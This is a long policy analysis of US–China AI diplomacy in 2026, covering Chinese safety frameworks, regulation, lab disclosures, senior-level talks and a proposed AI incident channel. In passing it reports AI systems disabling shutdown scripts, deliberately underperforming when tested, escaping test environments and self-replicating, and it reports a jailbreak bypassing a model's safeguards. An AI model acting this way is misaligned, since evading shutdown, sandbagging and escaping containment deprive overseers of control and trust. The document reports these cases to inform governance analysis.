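Sullivan doesn't discuss what Chinese developers do with a dangerous ability once they have it, or what their government requires of them, though both affect how much a six-month gap matters. He writes that Beijing distrusts American proposals for reducing risk but can be persuaded to accept one after enough patient work.

Chinese sources from 2026 support what Sullivan says about distrust. They also suggest he could have been more optimistic about the chance of agreement, because Chinese officials and Party writers now describe the worst dangers of AI much as American laboratories do. But China's practice lags behind these statements. Its binding rules mostly cover what chatbots tell the public, and its companies have published far less than the leading American ones about whether their models could help build a weapon or escape control.

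### Loss of control in official documents

TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, has issued three frameworks on AI safety. They are guidance, not law, but they show which dangers officials take seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes how they have changed. In September 2024 the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains resources on its own, copies itself and competes with humans for control. A year later it added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the regulator's website described the principle as a guard against threats to human survival.

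The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is less speculative. The committee cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and it wants common rules for catastrophic risks. But it also calls innovation the first priority and lists export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software as a safety risk.

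Xinhua reports that TC260 released this framework on 14 September 2026. The same day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun dismissed the American debate about AI's dangers as "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

Two days earlier, Amodei had called for AI companies to slow down. He had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese officials could therefore believe AI is dangerous and still reject his plan, because it would have left China with less computing power. Experts interviewed for *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, said that both sides of the American debate wanted to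 contain China. Outside government, the reaction was milder. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found Chinese technology and policy circles sceptical of a slowdown but not opposed to it, much like their American counterparts.

### The *Qiushi* essay

The starkest warning came on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), a writer using the name Qing Yuan states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, it could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. Jacques Thibodeau reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest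 language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Thibodeau adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that Qing Yuan doesn't call for a slowdown.

The warning is one sentence in a long essay, but the surrounding paragraph covers many of the risks Sullivan lists. Qing Yuan describes faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military command systems that leave less time for decisions, so that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan also writes that no country can manage these dangers alone, a premise Sullivan needed but didn't defend.

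Qing Yuan's essay proposes remedies that are much smaller than the dangers. It recommends that governments begin with non-sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Sullivan mentions climate and health too. Projects like these might build trust, but neither government would learn from them how to recognise a model that is hiding its abilities. Qing Yuan blames countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs for the lack of progress on harder subjects, including military AI and joint risk assessment.

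Party members look to *Qiushi* for approved thinking, so its editors would be unlikely to print a warning about human survival if the leadership thought the idea absurd. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on 27 November. But the essay appeared three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, when it would help China to look responsible, so an American official might give it less weight.

An earlier article on the same website, Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), combined alarm with blame more openly. Written after the Hugging Face breach, it compared OpenAI's models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong took the danger seriously, mentioning both Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely and Yann LeCun's view that such fears are projection. The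 article presented the breach as proof that the United States pays too little attention to safety. A month later, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got out of a British test environment, according to The Straits Times.

### What developers have to do

China has no single national law on AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plan in 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. *NDRC to Speed Up the AI Law* (TMTPost, 2026) reports that the government's economic planning agency promised in July 2026 to speed up the law. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, repeated the promise on 3 November and also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (Caixin, 2026). He gave no date, and a second promise in four months is weak evidence that a law is close.

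Chinese developers are already under more regulation than this suggests. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a chatbot able to influence opinion must assess its safety and file it with the internet regulator before launch. A TC260 standard from 2024 sets pass marks:

| Test questions | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions covering 31 listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
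| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 31 risks begin with content that violates "core socialist values", and continue with discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A model could pass all three tests and still be able to plan a cyberattack. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company hasn't offered to the public, so they don't cover a powerful system that escapes from a laboratory before launch.

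In May 2026, Chinese regulators issued guidelines for AI agents that come closer to the dangers on Sullivan's list. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The regulators name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Chinese standards let developers hire outside assessors, but Beijing, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

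American rules have almost the opposite strengths. Congress has not required developers to pass a government test before releasing a model. But a California law took effect in January 2026 that, as passed, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally, and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It doesn't let officials approve or reject a model.

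The difference matters for Sullivan's worry about private companies. A Chinese regulator can already keep a chatbot off the market by refusing its filing. Beijing could therefore carry out an agreement on testing more easily than Washington could, though it would first have to change what it tests for.

### What Chinese laboratories publish

The most thorough Chinese work on extreme risks comes from research institutes, not from the companies with the most popular models. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. Its researchers set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. No model they tested crossed a red line. Most passed the yellow line on persuasion, and the researchers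 could not rule out that most had also passed it on biology and chemistry. All the cyberattack results were below the yellow line, but they are a poor guide to models released since, because AI has become much better at hacking.

Researchers at Fudan University published a more alarming result in December 2024. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, Pan and colleagues gave two models tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. Meta's Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen in 90%. This was far from an escape, because the models were following an instruction and had little to stop them. But the researchers were willing to publish an unflattering result about a leading Chinese company's model.

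Companies have disclosed less. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments, which included having teams try to break their models. A year later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter controls, graded eight developers in its AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. DeepSeek and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) got a D, as did the American companies xAI and Meta, and Alibaba got a D−.

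Grades like these partly measure openness. In an earlier edition, the institute cautioned that Chinese companies publish less about themselves by custom and rely less on self-regulation because the state regulates them. A company may have run tests and shown the results only to officials, but outsiders can still test the finished models. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, but the difference is too large to dismiss as bias.

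These figures describe models more than a year old, and the best-known developers may have improved their testing since then. But China had nearly 1,000 large language models by October 2026, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in Thorbecke (2026), *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. A regulator with a question bank about political speech would struggle to find the few with dangerous abilities.

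### What Beijing wants from talks

Beijing wants Washington to treat it as an equal. In May 2026 Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". In *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three Fudan University researchers put more emphasis on another of his phrases, "the two AI superpowers", and interpreted his remarks as the first public American admission that China is a peer. The two sides can still hold talks even if American officials think the US lead is the reason for them and Chinese officials think equality is. They may find it harder to agree on whose tests to use, since Bessent also spoke of spreading American practices and values to the world.

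The Fudan researchers agree with Sullivan that terrorists and criminals could misuse powerful models, for example to develop biological weapons. But they call chips "the most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of each government's sincerity in AI talks. By that standard, the American rule of 16 November on remote access to chips was a poor start.

Yet Beijing will not accept chips on just any terms. The Fudan researchers cite a Reuters report that Washington had approved H200 purchases by about ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 chips each. The total could have reached 750,000 chips, enough for more than twenty simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations. By late May, Nvidia had delivered none. The researchers explain that Beijing feared tampering while the chips were in the United States for testing, and that paying Washington a share of the revenue would amount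 to accepting its authority over the supply chain. Chinese companies could also buy domestic chips, which made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025. Beijing might therefore refuse a "chips for safety" bargain if Washington could later tighten the conditions on supply.

China also wants a leading role in writing global AI rules. A government white paper in June 2026 set out China's record, including a Global AI Governance Initiative and an annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. At the launch, an official said China supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to *China Will Explore Cooperation on AI Regulation* (National Business Daily, 2026). A World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, began work in Shanghai this year. At the July conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, according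 to Asia Times (2026).

These initiatives appeal to countries that have little AI of their own. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures in which a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of AI venture capital, and presents China as speaking for the rest. But China has many models of its own. The Fudan researchers cite a count of 30 notable Chinese models in 2025, compared with 50 American ones.

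Beijing's preference for wide forums could be awkward for Sullivan, who wants bilateral talks. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng called for cooperation on software vulnerabilities, risk warnings and emergency response, practical steps that Sullivan would probably welcome. But he placed them in a multilateral framework, according to *AI Safety Challenges Need a Response from All Countries* (Sina Finance, 2026). Other Chinese statements leave room for both approaches. Caixin reported that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors in October that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to develop and control AI together. Beijing has little reason to choose between the approaches, since talks with Washington give it the rank of a superpower and the Shanghai organisation gives it followers.

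### Is China running the same race?

Some experts on China think its leaders care less about building a superintelligence than about getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, argued in June 2026 that the country's advantage lay in having more factories and more uses for AI, never in building the largest model. He said the companies that install AI would earn more than the ones that make it. A government plan from August 2025 sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, points out that the many Americans who argue that the United States cannot slow down because China won't often admit, when making the argument, that they are not experts on China.

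Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the strategy both to official policy and to constraints on Chinese industry, including a shortage of advanced chips. A country that can't build the largest models has good reason to play down the importance of size. Even so, Chinese companies seem to want to lead. Thibodeau reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". He gets the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AI that matches humans, but not yet in AI that far surpasses them. If he is right, they could be working towards the danger described in the *Qiushi* essay without expecting it to arise.

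Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, offer a more useful way to predict Beijing's behaviour. They find that since 2017 it has tightened control over AI when leaders felt confident in China's strength and loosened it to promote growth when they feared falling behind. This is a problem for Sullivan because chip controls that hold China back could also make its government less willing to restrain its developers.

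A more cynical view is that Beijing uses safety language as a diplomatic tool to criticise American companies, court developing countries and describe export controls as a threat to everyone's safety. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, found that concern about safety was rising in Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition, and the documents of 2026 fit that description. But the cynical view doesn't explain why TC260 put loss of control into technical guidance for Chinese developers two years before *Qiushi* took it up, or why regulators wrote it into guidelines that cost Chinese companies money. The Communist Party also has its own motive for preventing loss of control, since it insists on controlling every important institution and is unlikely to exempt AI.

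Beijing seems to be genuinely concerned about AI risk and to use that concern for advantage wherever it can. The promised AI law will be better evidence of how serious that concern is than another essay. If the law requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, the government will have made a sacrifice for safety that brings it no diplomatic reward.

### Safety in parallel

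In proposing "AI safety in parallel", Sheehan assumes that neither government will restrain itself as a favour to the other. He expects the most important decisions to happen inside each country, for selfish reasons. American and Chinese experts would then exchange selected lessons through official talks or, on less sensitive subjects, unofficial Track 2 talks. As a test of what to share, he suggests that Americans should want even an adversary to use a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

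He thinks both countries have something to teach. American labs have more experience with frontier safety research, and Chinese regulators have spent four years registering and testing models, which he says did not dramatically slow innovation.

The exchanges would also let each government judge how well the other understands a danger. American officials can't simply believe a Chinese counterpart who says that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously", but a few hours of detailed questions would usually reveal whether anyone had worked on it. This is useful even if the two sides don't trust each other, because a government that knows nothing about its rival's precautions will tend to assume there are none and hurry.

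Sheehan's plan and Sullivan's are compatible, since Sheehan also wants official talks. They differ over what the talks are for. Sullivan hopes that rivals will manage dangers together, as they did in a small way in Lima. Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus. If trust stayed low, the two approaches would probably achieve different things:

| Danger | Safety in parallel | Sustained senior talks |
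| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental military clash | Little, because one side's careful testing doesn't tell the other what a drone's move means | Explanations of how each side's systems behave, if officers attend |
| Bioweapons | Better safeguards in both countries | A shared minimum standard, though a hard one to check |
| Misaligned system | Better tests and earlier recognition of problems | A senior official to call, but no technical solution |
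| Racing | Less fear that the other side ignores safety | A promise of restraint that neither could rely on |

The parallel approach is the safer choice, because each country would keep its improvements even if the talks collapsed. But self-interest gives neither country much reason to prevent harm to foreigners. A Chinese company that releases an open-weight model gains customers at home and suffers little of the harm if an American terrorist uses it. An American laboratory whose AI agent breaks into a Chinese bank is in a similar position. A government may also understand a danger and race anyway. Only pressure or a promise from the other side could change that, and either would have to come from senior officials.

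Chips would also be an early test of Sheehan's approach. He says Washington should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety for weaker export controls, but the Fudan researchers regard US concessions on chips as the proof that Washington is sincere. Safety talks could survive that disagreement if technical experts kept meeting while others argued about chips, but the two governments failed to keep the subjects separate at their one-day meeting in Geneva in 2024.

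## Have the two governments done what Sullivan asked for?

The United States and China have done part of what Sullivan asked for. In 2026 they held official talks on AI, led by much more senior people than the talks in Geneva, and both governments described the subject as including risks. It is less clear that the talks are sustained, because a second round was due in November and neither government appears to have confirmed that it took place.

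A new AI model, rather than Sullivan's essay, seems to have changed Washington's mind. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the debut of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments, and that quiet discussions about an emergency channel followed before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May. One person it quotes had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the earlier dialogue, and recalled that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

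### From Beijing to New York

None of the main announcements from the Beijing summit concerned AI. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, lists the high-level announcements in the White House fact sheet of 17 May: a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", shared positions on Iran and North Korea, and new boards for trade and investment. Bessent spoke separately about an AI protocol on non-state actors, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed an official dialogue on AI, but the two governments had not published an agreed subject for their talks.

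By July, the US government had chosen Bessent to lead its delegation. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described the planned meeting as the first official AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump. Four days before the meeting, Bessent signalled that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop: U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China*).

Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for trade talks, in New York on 20 September. China's public account of what they said about AI is one sentence long and names no topics. Four days after the meeting, a commerce ministry spokesperson described tariff cuts, the new trade and investment bodies and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. The spokesperson added that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global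 Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). "First" refers to that mechanism, so it doesn't contradict the Geneva meeting of 2024.

Bessent gave much more detail, telling CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Bessent Says US and China Will Hold More AI Safety Talks in Shenzhen*. He hoped to start work on protocols covering AI agents that get out of control and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace. These topics match two of the dangers on Sullivan's list, misaligned systems and terrorists with powerful tools. But they were the topics Washington hoped to discuss, and no Chinese statement shows that Beijing had accepted them.

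In the same interview, Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face breach and said AI laboratories could slow down whenever they like. His view of who was at fault is reasonable, but it offers little to a Chinese official who worries about American models and would want to know what Washington will do if a laboratory chooses not to slow down.

The New York meeting included a Chinese vice-premier and a US cabinet secretary, which clearly satisfies Sullivan's request for senior officials. To Geneva, China had sent the head of a foreign ministry department, and the US had sent a White House senior director and an acting special envoy. A vice-premier and a cabinet secretary can settle questions that those officials would have had to refer upwards. The two governments also moved a little faster, taking four months to get from a presidential promise to a first meeting, compared with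 six before Geneva.

### The Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and this time the two governments gave nearly matching accounts of their AI talks. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported a dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same channel and called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. It promised another "high-level exchange" on risks and benefits by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

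In September 2026 Xinhua put "risks" in the first sentence of an urgent bulletin, which is the year's best evidence that Beijing accepts AI risk as a subject for talks. Beijing's main summaries of the Woodside and Lima summits had left out the risks of AI. The phrase "next round" also suggests that Beijing counted the New York talks as the first round, although its commerce ministry had presented them as part of trade consultations.

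The two governments do not seem to use the same name for what they are discussing. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's bulletin still used "artificial intelligence". In its account of the Shenzhen summit two months later, Xinhua used the Chinese for "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's words and "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's.

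The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could cause practical trouble because it wouldn't settle a later disagreement over, for example, whether the talks cover a drone's targeting software. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than humans, while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for the technology in general. Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi had discussed the subject without going into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

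Both governments also presented the dialogue as compatible with rapid development. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Sullivan could accept both positions, since he wants the talks to run alongside competition.

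### Did the November round take place?

After the New York meeting, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit group in New York, that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test powerful models before launch and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*.

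It is unclear whether officials held a separate session. On 24 November, a photo caption in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. The caption accompanied Abiri's opinion essay *What Should the US–China AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* (2026). The Chinese readout of the Shenzhen summit, Xinhua's *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump* (2026), doesn't mention a round of the dialogue.

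Both officials who led the New York talks were in Shenzhen. Bessent travelled there for the summit, and Xinhua lists He Lifeng among those at the presidents' meeting. They could have discussed AI in private, or Washington may count the summit itself as the November round. But Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the presidents met for only an hour. Speaking through interpreters, they covered Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migration, telephone fraud, Iran and American farm exports as well as AI, so they can't have had time to compare methods for testing frontier models.

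Ng reports that the Board of Trade, one of the bodies the two presidents created after their May summit, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. China's commerce ministry announced the meeting six days later and said that an agricultural working group would soon meet too. No similar announcement about AI seems to have followed. Officials may have met quietly, so the lack of an announcement doesn't prove that they missed the deadline, but it does mean that nobody outside the two governments can say who attended any second round or what came of it.

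Sullivan asked for sustained talks because the Geneva talks had produced no results. The New York talks improved on them in one respect, because the two governments set a month for the next round, whereas in 2024 they had promised only "an appropriate time". If they did not meet that month, the improvement was small.

### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

The most striking claim about the Shenzhen summit comes from a television interview. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives his words. They describe something broader than the Lima sentence of 2024, and much less firmly documented:

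| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Both governments' written summaries | An interview with the US Treasury Secretary |
| Wording | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" |
| Weapons covered | Nuclear | All, though perhaps only in major operations |
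| What humans must do | Control the decision | Be involved |
| Chinese text | The same commitment | A general call to keep AI under human control |

Bessent described the scope in three ways. He first spoke of "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Taken literally, the first version would change how armed forces work. The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The Pentagon would probably have announced a change that large, with details, so the presidents more likely discussed one of the narrower versions.

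The narrower versions don't cover the kind of accident that talks could do most to prevent. A clash between two naval drones could start a crisis even though it is not a major operation. The two governments would also have to define "major operation" and decide whether a cyberattack on a power grid counts as one.

"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer who approves whatever the software recommends is involved in the decision, but "control" at least implies that the officer could decide otherwise.

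Xinhua's readout supports Bessent only in part. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His statement covers much more than weapons, but Xinhua attributes it to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. The only points it attributes to both presidents are that the meeting was positive and constructive, and that they will draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability". The readout also does not include the "minimum guardrails" for AI that BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reported from the summit.

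Despite the omission, nothing in the Chinese text contradicts Bessent, and Xi may well have agreed with Trump in conversation. In Lima, Beijing also left military AI out of its main readout, then published its acceptance of the language a day later. But in 2024 Sullivan could point to matching sentences in two official documents. A Chinese officer who wanted to cite the Shenzhen understanding against an autonomous weapon would have only the US Treasury secretary's word. The planned action plan would be an obvious place to put the understanding in writing.

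In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". His position is close to what Sullivan means by managed competition, although Sullivan would probably have wanted a written text.

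### Three nuclear powers and no mention of AI

Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen on 19 November. This was the first face-to-face meeting of the three countries' leaders, according to Xiong (2026), in *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump*. They issued a "Declaration toward Peace". In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, a scathing analysis for Newsweek, Croucher (2026) reduces the declaration to four points, none of which concerns AI: the countries with a veto should reform the United Nations, the world needs more refined fuel, international courts should not interfere in other people's affairs, and nuclear war is bad.

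The three presidents repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev said this in 1985, and the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no time frame. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the statement but said "we need much more than rhetoric". According to Reuters, Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and wouldn't force any country to comply.

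The meeting was a good opportunity to extend the Lima sentence to Russia. Sullivan says that Beijing hesitated in 2024 partly because Moscow had opposed similar language. With all three presidents present, Xi could have supported a shared sentence without publicly disagreeing with Putin. Russia would have had to change its position little, since Jensen and colleagues count it among the states that have already said in some form that humans will stay in control. Perhaps nobody proposed it, or perhaps Moscow still objects. If the three governments begin their dialogue on nuclear risks, AI in early warning and command systems would be a natural subject.

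China's agreement to any nuclear dialogue is notable because Beijing has long resisted American efforts to draw it into formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. But the agreement sets no date, so the talks could easily be postponed, as happened in the two years after Geneva.

### What do finance and trade officials change?

Sullivan did not say which department should lead the talks. Both governments have given the work to their tariff negotiators. CCTV News, the Chinese state broadcaster, names Bessent as the US lead and He Lifeng as the Chinese lead for the AI dialogue in New York. China's commerce ministry said it would handle follow-up work from that round of consultations through the trade mechanism.

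This arrangement gives the talks an established forum, which the Geneva channel never had. The New York meeting was the eighth round of trade consultations, so the two teams already knew each other and were used to meeting. Both leads also have authority at home, though Bessent has less over chips. The Commerce Department issued the November restrictions, and he has voiced differences with its secretary, Howard Lutnick, over AI chip policy, as AsiaOne reports.

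The main drawback is that trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, and chips, tariffs and safety can now come up in the same talks. Two days after Bessent's November speech, the state newspaper China Daily published a Chinese-language editorial that backed AI dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports. A Chinese negotiator can make that argument in the trade consultations without changing the subject, whereas in Geneva, Chinese diplomats had to raise chips at a meeting the Americans had called to discuss risk.

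The AI talks may also depend on the trade truce, which the two governments have extended to 10 January 2027. While both governments want calm relations, this link protects the talks, and the Shenzhen summit went ahead despite the chip rule. If the truce collapsed, the talks would lose that protection.

The choice of officials probably also affects which subjects are discussed. A finance ministry can discuss hotlines, testing practices and non-state actors without asking its armed forces to reveal anything. Bessent's list after New York did not include accidental military escalation, where Sullivan's case for talks is strongest. The Shenzhen understanding does concern the armed forces, but neither Bessent nor He Lifeng has command over them. Xinhua's list of Chinese officials at the summit names no military officer, though it ends with "and others". CBS News mentions military talks continuing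 alongside the trade talks in September, and those would be a better place to work out what human involvement means on a ship or in a command post.

The governments could keep Bessent and He Lifeng in charge and have specialists work under them. The Board of Trade already has a working group for agriculture. An AI dialogue could have one for model testing, with engineers from both governments, and another for the armed forces. Neither government has announced such a plan.

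### How supporters and sceptics judge the talks

Some former American officials support the talks for reasons that Sullivan doesn't give. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, they argue that discussing AI safety gives Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for an American audience because the United States would benefit even if China broke every promise it made, but a poor one for Beijing, which already suspects that American proposals on risk have another purpose. Chinese officials can learn about American weaknesses in the same way, so the talks can suit both governments even if neither trusts the other.

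In July, Chinese state media and other Chinese commentators said that the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reports. Bessent had said in May that the United States could talk because it was ahead. Each audience therefore hears that the rival agreed to talk out of weakness, which makes it easy for both governments to attend but awkward for either to concede anything.

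Sceptics point to the lack of results. The Heritage Foundation concluded that the Beijing summit had produced few major new deals. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) doubted that the Shenzhen declarations would change the big disputes, including the one over AI. These are fair judgments of the summits, but Sullivan asked for a process that might begin modestly. A lack of deals in the first year therefore doesn't count heavily against it, though a missed meeting would count for more.

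George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that starting with something easy could build mutual trust. Soybean sales may build trust between the two presidents, but they seem less likely to persuade either military to explain its drones.

The presidents seem to disagree about where the talks should lead. Xi called in Shenzhen for closer coordination against AI's dangers, whereas Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. These positions are compatible for now, because officials can exchange warnings and testing methods without regulating anybody, but they would conflict if the talks moved on to requirements for developers. Abiri argues in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a system. Bessent's plan to compare pre-release testing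 comes close, but comparing tests is voluntary, and Trump's remark suggests that he would like it to stay voluntary.

Sullivan's essay doesn't require regulation, so Trump's position leaves most of his requests within reach. By early December, the two governments had met them to very different degrees:

| Sullivan's request | Progress in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Official talks | Yes |
| Senior officials | Yes, a vice-premier and a cabinet secretary |
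| A sustained series | One confirmed round, with the second uncertain |
| An immediate start | First round nearly nine months after the essay appeared |
| Risk as the subject | Yes in both governments' September accounts, though most detail comes from Bessent |
| Shared benefits too | Mentioned in September, with no project announced |
| Wider participation | No announced role for companies or scientists |

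### Miami in December

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce have been left for that meeting, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The truce is due to expire less than a month later, so trade will probably take up most of the time.

Discussing AI would take little of that time if officials prepare properly. The two governments could confirm whether the November round took place and set a date for the next one. They could also publish the Shenzhen understanding in English and Chinese, which would show whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described.

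## How would a US–China channel for AI incidents work?

The US and China would use the incident channel to warn each other about serious events involving AI. It is the most concrete step the two governments have agreed to take on AI risk, and it fits Sullivan's advice to start small. By early December 2026, neither government had published rules for the channel or said it was running.

### What Bessent proposed

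Bessent put the idea to He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. He called it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (2026), an Associated Press report. The next day, Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the talks had left out chip controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. Beijing agreed within the week, during Xi's visit to Washington. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

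Most of the terms in that description still need to be defined. Wang Zhiyuan, a Chinese commentator, says in an article on the website Huxiu that the two sides have not agreed on who decides whether an incident is serious, and that Beijing doesn't want Washington to set the threshold alone. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?* (2026), a post from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists other open questions: which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't report. Bessent has not publicly mentioned any penalty for failing to report.

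"Its models" is also ambiguous. Suppose criminals in a third country download a Chinese open-weight model, alter it and use it to attack American hospitals. The developer may not know about the attack, and Beijing could reasonably say that China wasn't responsible for reporting it.

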